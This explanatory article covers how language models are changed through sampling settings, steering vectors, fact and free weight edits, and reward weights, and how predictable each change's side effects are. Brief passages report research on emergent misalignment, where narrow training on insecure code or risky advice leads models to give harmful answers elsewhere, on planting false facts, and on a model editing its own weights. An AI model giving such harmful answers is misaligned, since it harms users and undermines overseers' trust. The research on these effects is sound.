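# Granularity of Control Interfaces and the Predictability of Model Edits

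## Where a language model can be changed

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. People can change a trained model's behaviour in several ways. Some are coarse, such as adjusting a single number that makes all output more or less random. Others are fine, such as replacing one stored fact or a few dozen numbers out of hundreds of millions. A *control interface* is any defined way of changing a model's behaviour, together with its settings and the place where it acts. One might expect finer interfaces to have more predictable results, because they change less of the model. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on editing facts and steering models' internal states. In November 2026, researchers added experiments in which language models rewrote their own weights and those of other networks.

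Repetition is a useful first example because a developer can try to reduce it through nearly all of these interfaces. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small, publicly downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen team, often gets stuck when set to write out its reasoning before answering. The team reports on the model's Hugging Face page, *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, that it enters "thinking loops" more readily than the other Qwen3.5 models and may then fail to stop. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that a model in such a loop usually repeats "Wait, let me reconsider" until its token budget runs out.

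Other models also get stuck in repetition loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that loops also occur in tool calls and other structured output. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, explains that loops are hard to leave because a sequence the model has just produced becomes more likely to recur.

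Rewording the request did not stop the Gemma loops, but a developer can intervene at several quite different points in the system. One option is to raise the *presence penalty*, a sampling setting that makes the model less likely to reuse any word it has already used. The developer can also add a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, train it further with a penalty for repeated phrases, or edit some of its weights directly.

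### One token through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard account of how they work. A transformer's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 873 million of them, and they stay the same for every input text. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes anew for each text, using the weights.

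Suppose the text ends in "Wait," and the model must continue it. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a row in an embedding table, and that row becomes the token's starting vector. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the table has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers each.

The vector then passes through 24 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

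$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a running sum that researchers call the *residual stream*. A block can only add to this sum, though what it adds may cancel something that an earlier block added.

Attention carries information between positions. For the current token it works out how relevant each earlier position is, and adds a mixture of what those positions hold. This is how three earlier copies of a phrase can influence the fourth. (Three out of every four layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B use a cheaper variant, linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text.)

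The MLP block uses only the vector at the current position. Its first matrix compares that vector with a large set of patterns, and a nonlinear function turns the result of each comparison into one number, the activation of one *neuron*. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 3,584 neurons per layer. The second matrix holds a vector for every neuron. The block multiplies each of these vectors by its neuron's activation and adds the results. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory lookup, with the patterns as keys and the second matrix's vectors as values. Methods for editing single facts rely heavily on this interpretation.

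After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A sampler then draws one token from the probability distribution over tokens and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next position.

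### Where each interface acts

*Sampling settings* apply after the network computes the logits and before a token is drawn. Temperature divides every logit by the same number. A presence penalty, as *MAGA-Bench* (2026) defines it, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, no matter how many times. The developers of Qwen3.5-0.8B suggest a penalty between 0 and 2. Temperature and the presence penalty are both *dials*, meaning controls with one number. Neither changes the network's computation on a given text.

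*Steering vectors* change a model's activations. In the most common method, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, averages each set's activations at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that generate protein sequences, using examples with little repetition and examples with a lot. During generation, a program multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) gives a general formulation in which the strength can vary by layer and token position.

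*Weight edits* change a model's stored matrices. A *fact edit* targets one association, such as the name of a person's employer. The editor picks the matrix or matrices that seem to hold the association and computes a change that should make the model give the new answer. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) distinguishes such edits from ordinary training because the methods compute a compact update from statistics gathered while running the model and a target vector found by optimisation.

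In a *free weight edit*, the author may set any weight to any value instead of following a fixed recipe. Lazaridis and colleagues edited chosen neurons of Gemma 4 this way, for instance by setting a neuron's output vector to zero or flipping its sign. The author may also be another language model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an experiment by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra traced the looping of Qwen3.5-0.8B to two MLP blocks and rewrote 64 columns in each. Each column is the vector of 1,024 numbers that one neuron adds to the residual stream, so the edit covered 131,072 weights.

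*Reward weights* act earlier than all of these, while training is still setting the model's weights. Ordinary gradient training uses a measure of error called the *loss*, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should have produced. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It can also adjust only some of them, as Syed did by changing only the weights with the largest gradients and freezing the rest.

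Reinforcement learning trains a model with a scoring rule instead of target text. The model produces answers, the rule gives each one a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The rule often has several terms. One version in *HAPO* (2025), a study of how to train models to reason concisely, gives credit for a correct answer, adds a term for length, and subtracts the share of tokens inside repeated three-token sequences, multiplied by a constant called a reward weight. The user can adjust this constant, as with temperature, but must set it before training and then train the model to find out which of the model's own weights change, and by how much.

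Sometimes the reward itself causes the repetition. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that depended partly on length, and added a repetition penalty after the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Developers can also train a model against loops without using a reward. The Jais 3 developers gave all six of their models a short extra stage of preference training, with examples taken from each model's own looping output.

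### How long a change lasts, and who can make it

| Interface | Acts on | Lasts | How to undo it | Access it needs | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling setting | Logits, before the draw | One request | Leave it out of the next request | A service that accepts the setting, or a local copy | User or developer |
| Steering vector | Activations at chosen layers | As long as a program keeps adding it | Stop adding it | Code that runs inside the network | Whoever runs the model |
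| Fact edit | One or a few stored matrices | Until someone changes the weights again | Subtract the edit or restore a saved copy | Read and write access to the weights | Developer or researcher |
| Free weight edit | Any stored weights | Until someone changes the weights again | Restore a saved copy | Read and write access to the weights | Developer or researcher, or a model with the right tools |
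| Reward weight | The goal of training | As long as the trained weights stay in use | Return to a checkpoint from before the training | The training system, its data and its hardware | The company that trains the model |

Resetting a control does not always undo its effects. A user can reset the temperature at any moment, but the tokens drawn at the old setting remain in the conversation, and the model computes everything that follows from them. Text generated under a steering vector likewise remains after someone switches the vector off halfway through an answer. Weight edits are easy to reverse for anyone who kept the original file. Without it, reversal depends on knowing exactly what changed. Changes to reward weights are the hardest to undo, because training further with the constant set back to zero starts from the model's current state and does not reverse the earlier training.

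The same change to a model can be temporary or lasting. Adding a steering vector at every position has the same effect as a *bias term*, a constant stored in a layer, so a developer could save the vector as part of the model. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) more selectively converts a steering vector into small edits of individual attention heads and neurons. One reason for doing this is that fast serving software is built for the standard computation, and a program that changes activations departs from it.

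Access depends mostly on whether the weights are public. Anyone who downloads Qwen3.5-0.8B can use every interface in the table, given the skill and, for training, the hardware. A customer of a hosted model can send only text and the settings the provider accepts, and providers have been accepting fewer settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, the two common settings that restrict sampling to likely tokens. Users can instead choose an effort level, which governs how much work the model puts into an answer. The documentation for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists temperature and top_p as fixed.

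OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says only that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A table on the company's developer forum, under *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for November still mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set their own temperature, so the setting has not disappeared everywhere. It is a little odd that only the provider can now set temperature, about the simplest control there is, on several leading models, while a hobbyist can change any single weight in an open model.

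A model can also have write access to its own weights. In *Self-WSP* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B both answers mathematics questions and proposes edits to its weights, choosing from a catalogue of 318 weight arrays that the experimenters' system provides, though the experimenters decide what the model sees and which operations it may use.

### Held-out tests and rank correlation

When someone tries many edits and keeps the best one, its score tends to be partly luck, and the edit may do little on prompts outside the trial. A *held-out test* checks for this with problems that were not used to find or choose the edit. Lazaridis and colleagues searched for edits with eight prompts and eight random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the sampler's random draws, so that a run can be repeated). They then froze the chosen edits and ran them with eight new seeds on six other prompts, four paraphrases of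 the old ones and two new requests. *Self-WSP* similarly separates selection from testing. The system checks each edit on practice questions, and the editor has no access to the test sets.

Forecasts need a different kind of check. Suppose a researcher predicts which of five edits will do the most collateral damage, and then measures the damage. *Rank correlation* compares the two orderings and ignores the sizes. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

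$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the gap between an item's predicted rank and its measured one. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. If the forecast has the middle edit right but swaps the top two and the bottom two, the squared gaps add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. A forecaster can score a perfect 1 and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much damage each edit does. The measure also serves to compare two runs of the same method. Lazaridis and colleagues used it to see whether the neurons that looked most responsible for one loop also ranked high in another.

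## What the granularity of a control means

The *grain* of a control interface is how finely it lets its user choose what to change. A control can be fine-grained in three senses. It may change few parts of the model, for example one neuron out of thousands. It may make a specific change, such as replacing one person's employer, rather than a broad one, such as making the model more polite in general. Or it may change what the model writes after only a handful of prompts.

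These properties often come apart, and temperature is the simplest case. The logits are the output matrix times the model's final vector, so dividing them by a temperature $T$ gives

$$\frac{z}{T} = \frac{W_U h}{T} = \left(\tfrac{1}{T} W_U\right) h$$

In Qwen3.5-0.8B the output matrix holds about 254 million numbers. Setting the temperature to 0.5 has exactly the same effect as doubling all of them at this one step. There is a route in between, too. Just before the output matrix, the model rescales its final vector using a stored gain for each of the 1,024 entries, and doubling those gains also doubles every logit. So the same change in behaviour amounts to one number, about a thousand or a quarter of a billion, depending on where someone writes it down. (The doubling has to be confined to the output step because Qwen3.5-0.8B uses the same stored matrix as its embedding table, as does the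 model that Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained for most of his measurements. Doubling the stored matrix would alter the input vectors as well, so in such models the dial or the gains would have to do the job.)

Oskin's own edits separate content from inputs. He gave a spare neuron new input and output weights, which taught the model one association it had lacked. The target token rose from 578th place to first, and the model's loss on held-out text increased by 0.25%. A neuron in that model has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so the edit was small, and its content was also narrow.

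Whether the edit also affected few inputs depended on the activation function. Oskin's main model uses one that stays close to zero when the input does not match the neuron's pattern. He also trained versions with functions that are never zero, such as the sigmoid, so the new association appeared on every input and the edit needed a second part to work properly.

An edit that affects fewer inputs can require more model components. Oskin also built an edit that takes effect only if a certain token has appeared earlier in the text, and he needed an attention head to mark the token and a neuron two layers higher to detect the mark.

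*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) describes edits that change few parts of a model but have broad content. Frontier language models edited weaker ones so that they would do a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the frontier models measured how examples shift the weaker model's activations and then wrote that shift into its weights. The sparsest edits used a few nearly silent neurons that respond to the format of the prompt. The content of such an edit is a whole task, and it affects any input that shares the format.

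The number of weights changed is also a poor indicator of how much an edit achieves. In Takehi and colleagues' *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), editors changed 3.5% of the weights to repair a small control network and 0.016% to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics.

### When steering is a weight edit

Anyone can rewrite some steering operations exactly as weight edits. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the output $h = Wx$. Let $u$ be a direction, meaning a vector of length 1 associated with some behaviour. The product $u \cdot h$ measures how far the output points along $u$. To remove a share $a$ of that component, a program computes

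$$h' = h - a\,(u \cdot h)\,u$$

Substituting $Wx$ for $h$ and collecting terms gives

$$h' = \left(W - a\,u u^\top W\right)x$$

Anyone with write access can compute the matrix in brackets once and store it in place of $W$. The part subtracted from $W$ is the column $u$ times the row $a\,u^\top W$, so the change is a *rank-one edit*.

Suppose $W$ is the 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $u = (1, 0)$, $a = 0.5$ and $x = (3, 4)$. The unedited layer outputs $(6, 4)$. The component of this output along $u$ is 6, and steering subtracts half of it, leaving $(3, 4)$. The weight edit subtracts half of $u u^\top W$, which has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. This turns $W$ into the identity matrix, so the edited layer also outputs $(3, 4)$.

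Only one weight changed here, from 2 to 1, because the direction lies along an axis. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the same operation changes all four weights, and both methods give $(3.96, 1.28)$. Directions found in real models rarely line up with single neurons or coordinates, so removing one usually changes nearly every entry of the matrix, even though the user chose only a direction and a share.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used this identity with the sign reversed to amplify a direction associated with short answers. Averaged over five models, replies to requests for a very brief summary shrank from 108 tokens to 61. They varied the strength by layer because a uniform value of 1 had made the models produce broken text in early tests. Amplification can only multiply what is already present, so if a layer writes nothing along $u$ for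 some input, the output stays the same.

A constant steering vector, by contrast, shifts the activations by the same amount for every input. A stored bias can do the same. Glass and colleagues write that weights cannot absorb a constant offset, but the disagreement is mostly about whether a bias counts as a weight. A matrix alone always sends a zero input to a zero output, so it can't supply a constant. Oskin's main model has no bias terms, so saving a steering vector in it would require adding a new parameter to the architecture.

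Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, determine when a neighbouring layer can exactly absorb the edits made by a common family of steering methods. These methods use a *probe*, a classifier that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept, and push each activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the score is linear, that direction is the same everywhere and the result is an ordinary steering vector. If the score is quadratic, the push varies with the activation, but the steered activation is still a matrix times the original plus a constant, so a neighbouring layer can absorb the edit exactly. They prove that this fails for every smooth score more complicated than a quadratic. Removing a direction $u$ from an activation $h$ is a quadratic case, with the score $-\tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot h)^2$.

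Their result matters for which inputs a control affects. A rule like "steer only when the activation already points towards refusal" has a threshold, so no single matrix and bias can reproduce it. Storing such a rule in the model requires a nonlinear component, like the neuron that Oskin installed.

### What the layer cannot reach

The identity above covers one layer's output. The residual stream is a running sum, so steering it also changes what earlier layers wrote. Suppose the token's starting vector has a component of 4 along $u$ and the first layer adds 2. Halving the component in the running sum leaves 3, while halving it in the first layer's matrix leaves 5, because the original 4 is unchanged.

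One fix is to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, which Glass and colleagues list as the embedding table, the output matrix of each attention block and the second matrix of each MLP block. This gives the same result as removing a direction from the running sum after every step, but only if the direction is removed completely. Suppose the embedding and first layer together contribute 6 along the direction, a second layer adds 2, and the layers write the same amounts after the edit as before. Halving the direction in all the matrices halves each contribution once and leaves 4. Halving the running sum after each layer halves the earlier contributions again and leaves 2.5. A developer who tunes a strength of 0.5 as a steering setting and then copies it into the weights will therefore get a weaker effect.

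*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to activations and small changes to weights have closely related effects, and identifies where those effects differ. A simplified block returns $x + F(x)$, the input plus what the block computed from it. In a one-dimensional version of the paper's example, $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. Rescaling the weight on $F$ can change the result for 1 to almost any value, but the result for −1 stays at −1. Multiplying the block's output by a constant, as a linear steering rule would, changes both results.

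The weight edit is finer here in the inputs it affects only because it can't reach the part of the sum that bypasses the block. That part can be large. In the Llama model measured, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full block output.

### One family of weight updates

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build a general account on these overlaps. They treat fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and steering vectors as versions of one operation on a linear layer:

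$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) leaves the bias unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to the original matrix. The shorter dimension of these thin matrices, $r$, is the adapter's rank. Steering changes only the bias.

The methods differ in how many numbers they can adjust. The second MLP matrix in a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B maps 3,584 input values to 1,024 output values. Xu and colleagues' formulas give about 3.67 million numbers for fine-tuning this matrix, 36,864 for a rank-8 adapter, and 1,024 for a steering vector. The extra numbers let the edit depend on the input. A steering vector adds the same shift for every input, a rank-8 adapter responds to eight combinations of the input values, and full fine-tuning can respond to all of them.

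The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ are just as important for granularity, because they let a single number scale any stored change. A company could fine-tune millions of weights for politeness, store the difference from the original weights, and give users a slider from 0 to 1 that scales it. To the user, this control would look as coarse as temperature.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the similarity between the three methods extends to behaviour. They varied each method's multiplier on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with concepts that included power-seeking. Each prompt had two prepared answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. *Preference* is the balance of probability between the two answers, and *utility* is based on their combined probability. The curves had similar shapes for every method. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at small multipliers, then bent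 and flattened, while utility was highest near zero and fell as the multiplier moved away from zero in either direction.

Their formulas fit these curves closely, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. But they fitted several free parameters to each set of measurements after taking them, so the close fit shows that the curves have a common form, not that anyone could have predicted the strength at which the text would become incoherent. The utility measure is also rather narrow, since it tracks two prepared answers and would miss, for example, damage to the model's arithmetic.

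Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum in which information passes from a prompt to temporary activation vectors and then into fixed weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering is a distinct way of adapting a model because it is local and reversible and does not change the parameters. Their argument is compatible with the equations, which do not cover how long a change lasts or how to undo it.

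For rank-one edits, Sun and colleagues offer a more detailed breakdown. They write the change to a matrix as

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,u k^\top$$

For an input $h$, the edit adds $\lambda (k \cdot h)\,u$ to the output. The vector $u$ determines what changes, $k$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Removing a direction is the special case where $k$ is proportional to $W^\top u$, so the edit affects exactly those inputs for which the layer's output already had a component along $u$. Editing a fact instead requires a $k$ that matches the activations for a particular subject, such as a person's name.

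The formula also shows why a fact edit can be fine-grained in the content it targets but coarse in the weights it changes. In the Qwen matrix above, $u$ and $k$ together have 4,608 entries, but their product can alter all 3.67 million weights. Since $k \cdot h$ is seldom exactly zero, an edit aimed at one name will usually have some small effect on other names.

### Many settings, many effects

In 2010 the philosopher of science James Woodward defined a sense of *causal specificity* that captures part of what people want from a fine control. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) quotes the definition in full. A cause is highly specific in this sense if each of its many states reliably leads to one state of the effect, not too many of them lead to the same one, and most states of the effect can be reached from some state of the cause.

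Woodward's example is a radio tuner, where a slight turn tends to bring in a different station. *Causal control and genetic causation* (Stegmann, 2014) discusses this example alongside DNA copying in cells. Changing a base in the original strand changes the base in the copy. The enzyme that joins the new strand together is just as necessary, but varying its amount changes only how fast copying goes.

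How fine-grained a control temperature is depends on which effect is being considered. If the effect is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token, every temperature gives a different value, and a user can reach any level between near-certainty and an even spread. Temperature is a coarser control over what the model writes. It never changes which token is most probable, and the same setting does not reliably produce the same text because the sampler draws at random.

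The strength of a steering vector is again a single number, but its specificity varies. In the preference curves that Xu and colleagues measured, each setting gives a different preference at small strengths, while many settings give nearly the same one where the curve flattens. Swapping the vector for another also gives the user a large choice of content, though somebody has to find a vector for each behaviour first.

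A fact edit comes closest to the tuner. Its settings are the possible new answers, and a person's employer has thousands of these. A successful edit makes the model name the chosen employer. Weber considers a cause more specific when it maps more distinct states and when the mapping is closer to one-to-one, so a working fact editor is far more specific than any switch.

However, an editor that set the employer perfectly and garbled every unrelated answer would get the same score, because the definition applies to one effect at a time. Woodward treated the ideal of one cause with one effect as a separate sense of "specificity". Ostermann and colleagues use the word in much this second way, for an adaptation that causes little spillover into unrelated behaviour. Readers can easily mistake a claim about one sense for a claim about the other.

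Weber raises a different problem: the definition is too broad. Transfer RNA, the set of molecules that bring amino acids to a growing protein, would count as highly specific if an experimenter could swap the molecules after every step, although no cell does this. Weber therefore considers only changes that could also occur naturally and that the organism would survive.

Free weight edits need a similar restriction, which is to count only the settings that an editor has some method of finding. In principle they are the most specific control, since for any behaviour the architecture allows, some setting of the weights produces it. But almost nobody can say which setting that is, so a method for changing one fact may offer more control in practice than unrestricted access to 873 million weights.

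The table places the interfaces on the three meanings of grain.

| Interface | Parts touched | Content chosen | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | No stored weights; equivalent to rescaling the whole output matrix | Randomness of the output | All |
| Steering vector | No stored weights; equivalent to a bias at each steered layer | Usually one trait or concept | All, unless the program limits when it acts |
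| Fact edit | One or a few matrices, often nearly every entry in them | One association | Mainly texts that mention the subject, with weaker effects where activations overlap |
| Free weight edit | Anything from one weight to all of them | Whatever the author can work out how to write | Depends on the edit |
| Reward weight | Potentially every weight that training can adjust | One term of the scoring rule | Potentially all |

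## What makes a change predictable

A developer who edits a model may want to know whether the edit will work, whether it will keep working on new prompts, and what else it will change. An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another, so researchers score them separately. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) uses three common scores for fact edits. *Edit success* measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. *Edit generalization* repeats the test with ten rewordings of that prompt, and *locality* measures whether the model still answers random unrelated questions correctly.

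Rewording a prompt is a fairly mild test of whether an edit holds on new prompts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts directly in the weights, often got one aspect of a false fact into the model but did poorly on all three kinds of task.

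To assess side effects, a tester needs to know which other behaviours change, in which direction and by how much. A single overall score can hide all of this. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents models with the same overall rate of such answers but different profiles of misbehaviour.

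Repeating a procedure can also give a different result. In a blog post, *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a researcher generated 400 new answers from a model that others had made misaligned with risky financial advice. A judge model rated 9.85% of them misaligned, against about 21.5% in the original paper. Two other judge models rated 5.75% and 0.5% of the same answers misaligned, so the differences between the three judges come entirely from the measurement. Small details of the training data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length.

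A developer who makes several changes to a model needs to know whether they will interfere with one another. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning (removing unwanted knowledge) and compression (reducing the resources a model needs to run). They tried each pair in both orders and used two scores. The *order-free error* is the shortfall from perfect success in the better order, and the *order sensitivity* is the gap between the two orders. If a fact edit succeeds 60% of the time when compression comes after it and 90% when compression comes first, the order-free error is 0.1 and the order sensitivity is 0.3.

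The order of editing and compression often mattered a great deal. When compression meant setting some weights to zero, compressing first was generally better. When it meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the better order depended on the compression method. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. A developer could hardly have predicted this from the methods' purpose. These results show that the effects don't simply add, since order would then make no difference. But effects that don't depend on order may not add either, because two changes could damage each other equally in either order. The number of edits also matters, and *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most editing methods preserved a model's general abilities for a few dozen edits at most.

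### Small changes and foreseeable changes

Locality scores measure whether a change's side effects are small, not whether anyone could have foreseen them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected side effects in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They collected answers from a model before and after a change, and had a language model propose descriptions of the difference. A second language model then used each description to try to tell which version had written some new answers. They counted a description as a real difference if it passed a statistical test.

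One of the changes was large. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 had trained Llama 3.1 8B on a big collection of worked reasoning, and on prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. The most obvious one, that the model now reasoned step by step, would have surprised nobody who knew what the training data contained. (The model also became readier to accept human oversight, which Pope and colleagues found less obvious and explained only in hindsight.)

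Ten fact edits to Llama 3 8B barely changed its results on a standard yes-or-no personality test. In longer answers, however, the edited model often strayed to the subject of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

The apparent size of this change depends on the test. On the personality prompts, 41 of 135 proposed differences passed, far fewer than for the reasoning model. But on prompts about particular people and other named subjects, about 37 of 50 passed, compared with 25 of 50 for the reasoning model. On those prompts, the ten edits were easier to detect than a whole course of training, although they had looked negligible on a benchmark.

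Pope and colleagues measured all this after making the changes, whereas a forecast has to be made beforehand. The Tirana edit plausibly explains the Albanian drift, but finding it afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted that a singer's biography would end up in the USSR.

Whether a change can be predicted also depends on who is predicting it and how. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that much of it is predictable from the model before training. They measured the distance between the activations for each of 822 test prompts and the average for the harmful training prompts. The shorter the distance, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation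 of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

That is a strong result, though it probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many layers showed the pattern. The distances also predict only which prompts will be worst affected. Someone who didn't already know about emergent misalignment could not use the distances to predict that the model would do anything worse than write bad code.

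### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer plans to shorten a model's answers, and three forecasters predict how five other behaviours will change on a 100-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| | Measured | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | +6 | +30 | +1 | +5 |
| Expressions of doubt | +2 | +20 | +9 | −1 |
| Politeness | −2 | +10 | −15 | +1 |
| Use of examples | −8 | +5 | −8 | −7 |
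| Step-by-step explanation | −20 | +1 | −3 | −18 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Signs right** | | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Average size of change** | 7.6 | 13.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| **Average error** | | 17.6 | 8.4 | 2.0 |

Forecast A ranks the five behaviours correctly, from the largest increase to the largest decrease, so it has a perfect rank correlation. But it is nearly useless, because it predicts that all five will increase when three of them decrease.

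Forecast B gets every sign right, but its individual sizes are badly wrong, with politeness far too high and explanation far too low. The sizes still look well *calibrated*, meaning that predicted changes match measured ones on average, because the predictions average 7.2 points and the measurements 7.6. A proper check of calibration would need many forecasts, to test whether changes predicted to be about 10 points actually average about 10, and likewise for other sizes.

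Forecast C has by far the smallest error, but it gets the sign wrong for two changes. Both changes are only 2 points, so this may not matter. It would matter if one of those behaviours were helping with weapons, where a developer might care about any increase.

An average error needs something to compare it with. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, had language models forecast how training runs would continue, and compared them with the naive guess that the last observed value would simply repeat. Their *skill score* for a single run is

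$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the naive guess}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast only as accurate as the naive guess scores 0. For an edit, the natural naive guess is that nothing else changes. This guess has an average error of 7.6 in the table, so forecast C scores 0.74, B scores −0.11 and A scores −1.32. B gets all the signs right but is still slightly worse than predicting no side effects.

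Real forecasts are uneven in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a described change to the code, but no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Similarly, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts that usually had the right direction for the largest predicted effects but did not give calibrated sizes.

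The table rests on the assumption that all five changes are side effects. This is debatable for the use of examples, since a short answer has less room for them. Deciding which changes are side effects is much harder for a fact edit.

### Which beliefs should change with a fact

Suppose Maria, a nurse, has moved from a hospital in Leeds to one in Lisbon, and someone edits a model to update her employer. The model should presumably stop naming the Leeds hospital. It is less clear whether it should also change its answers about where she lives, which languages she speaks and who her friends are.

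Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that questions like these often have no agreed answer. Researchers want an edit to change whatever follows from the new fact, leave everything else alone, and keep the model's knowledge consistent. Philosophers have studied the same task for decades as *belief revision*, the question of how a rational agent should take in new information, so model editing inherits their unsolved problems.

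The classical theory of belief revision, published in 1985 and named AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, treats beliefs as sentences and sets rules for revising them. Camargo (2026) explains several of these rules in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. After a revision, an agent should believe nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new one and what follows from them. The wording of the new belief should make no difference, so model editors can test whether two phrasings of the same edit have the same effects. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent must give something up. Under AGM, it should drop the beliefs with the least explanatory power and information, but Hase and colleagues note that no single standard for choosing them is widely accepted.

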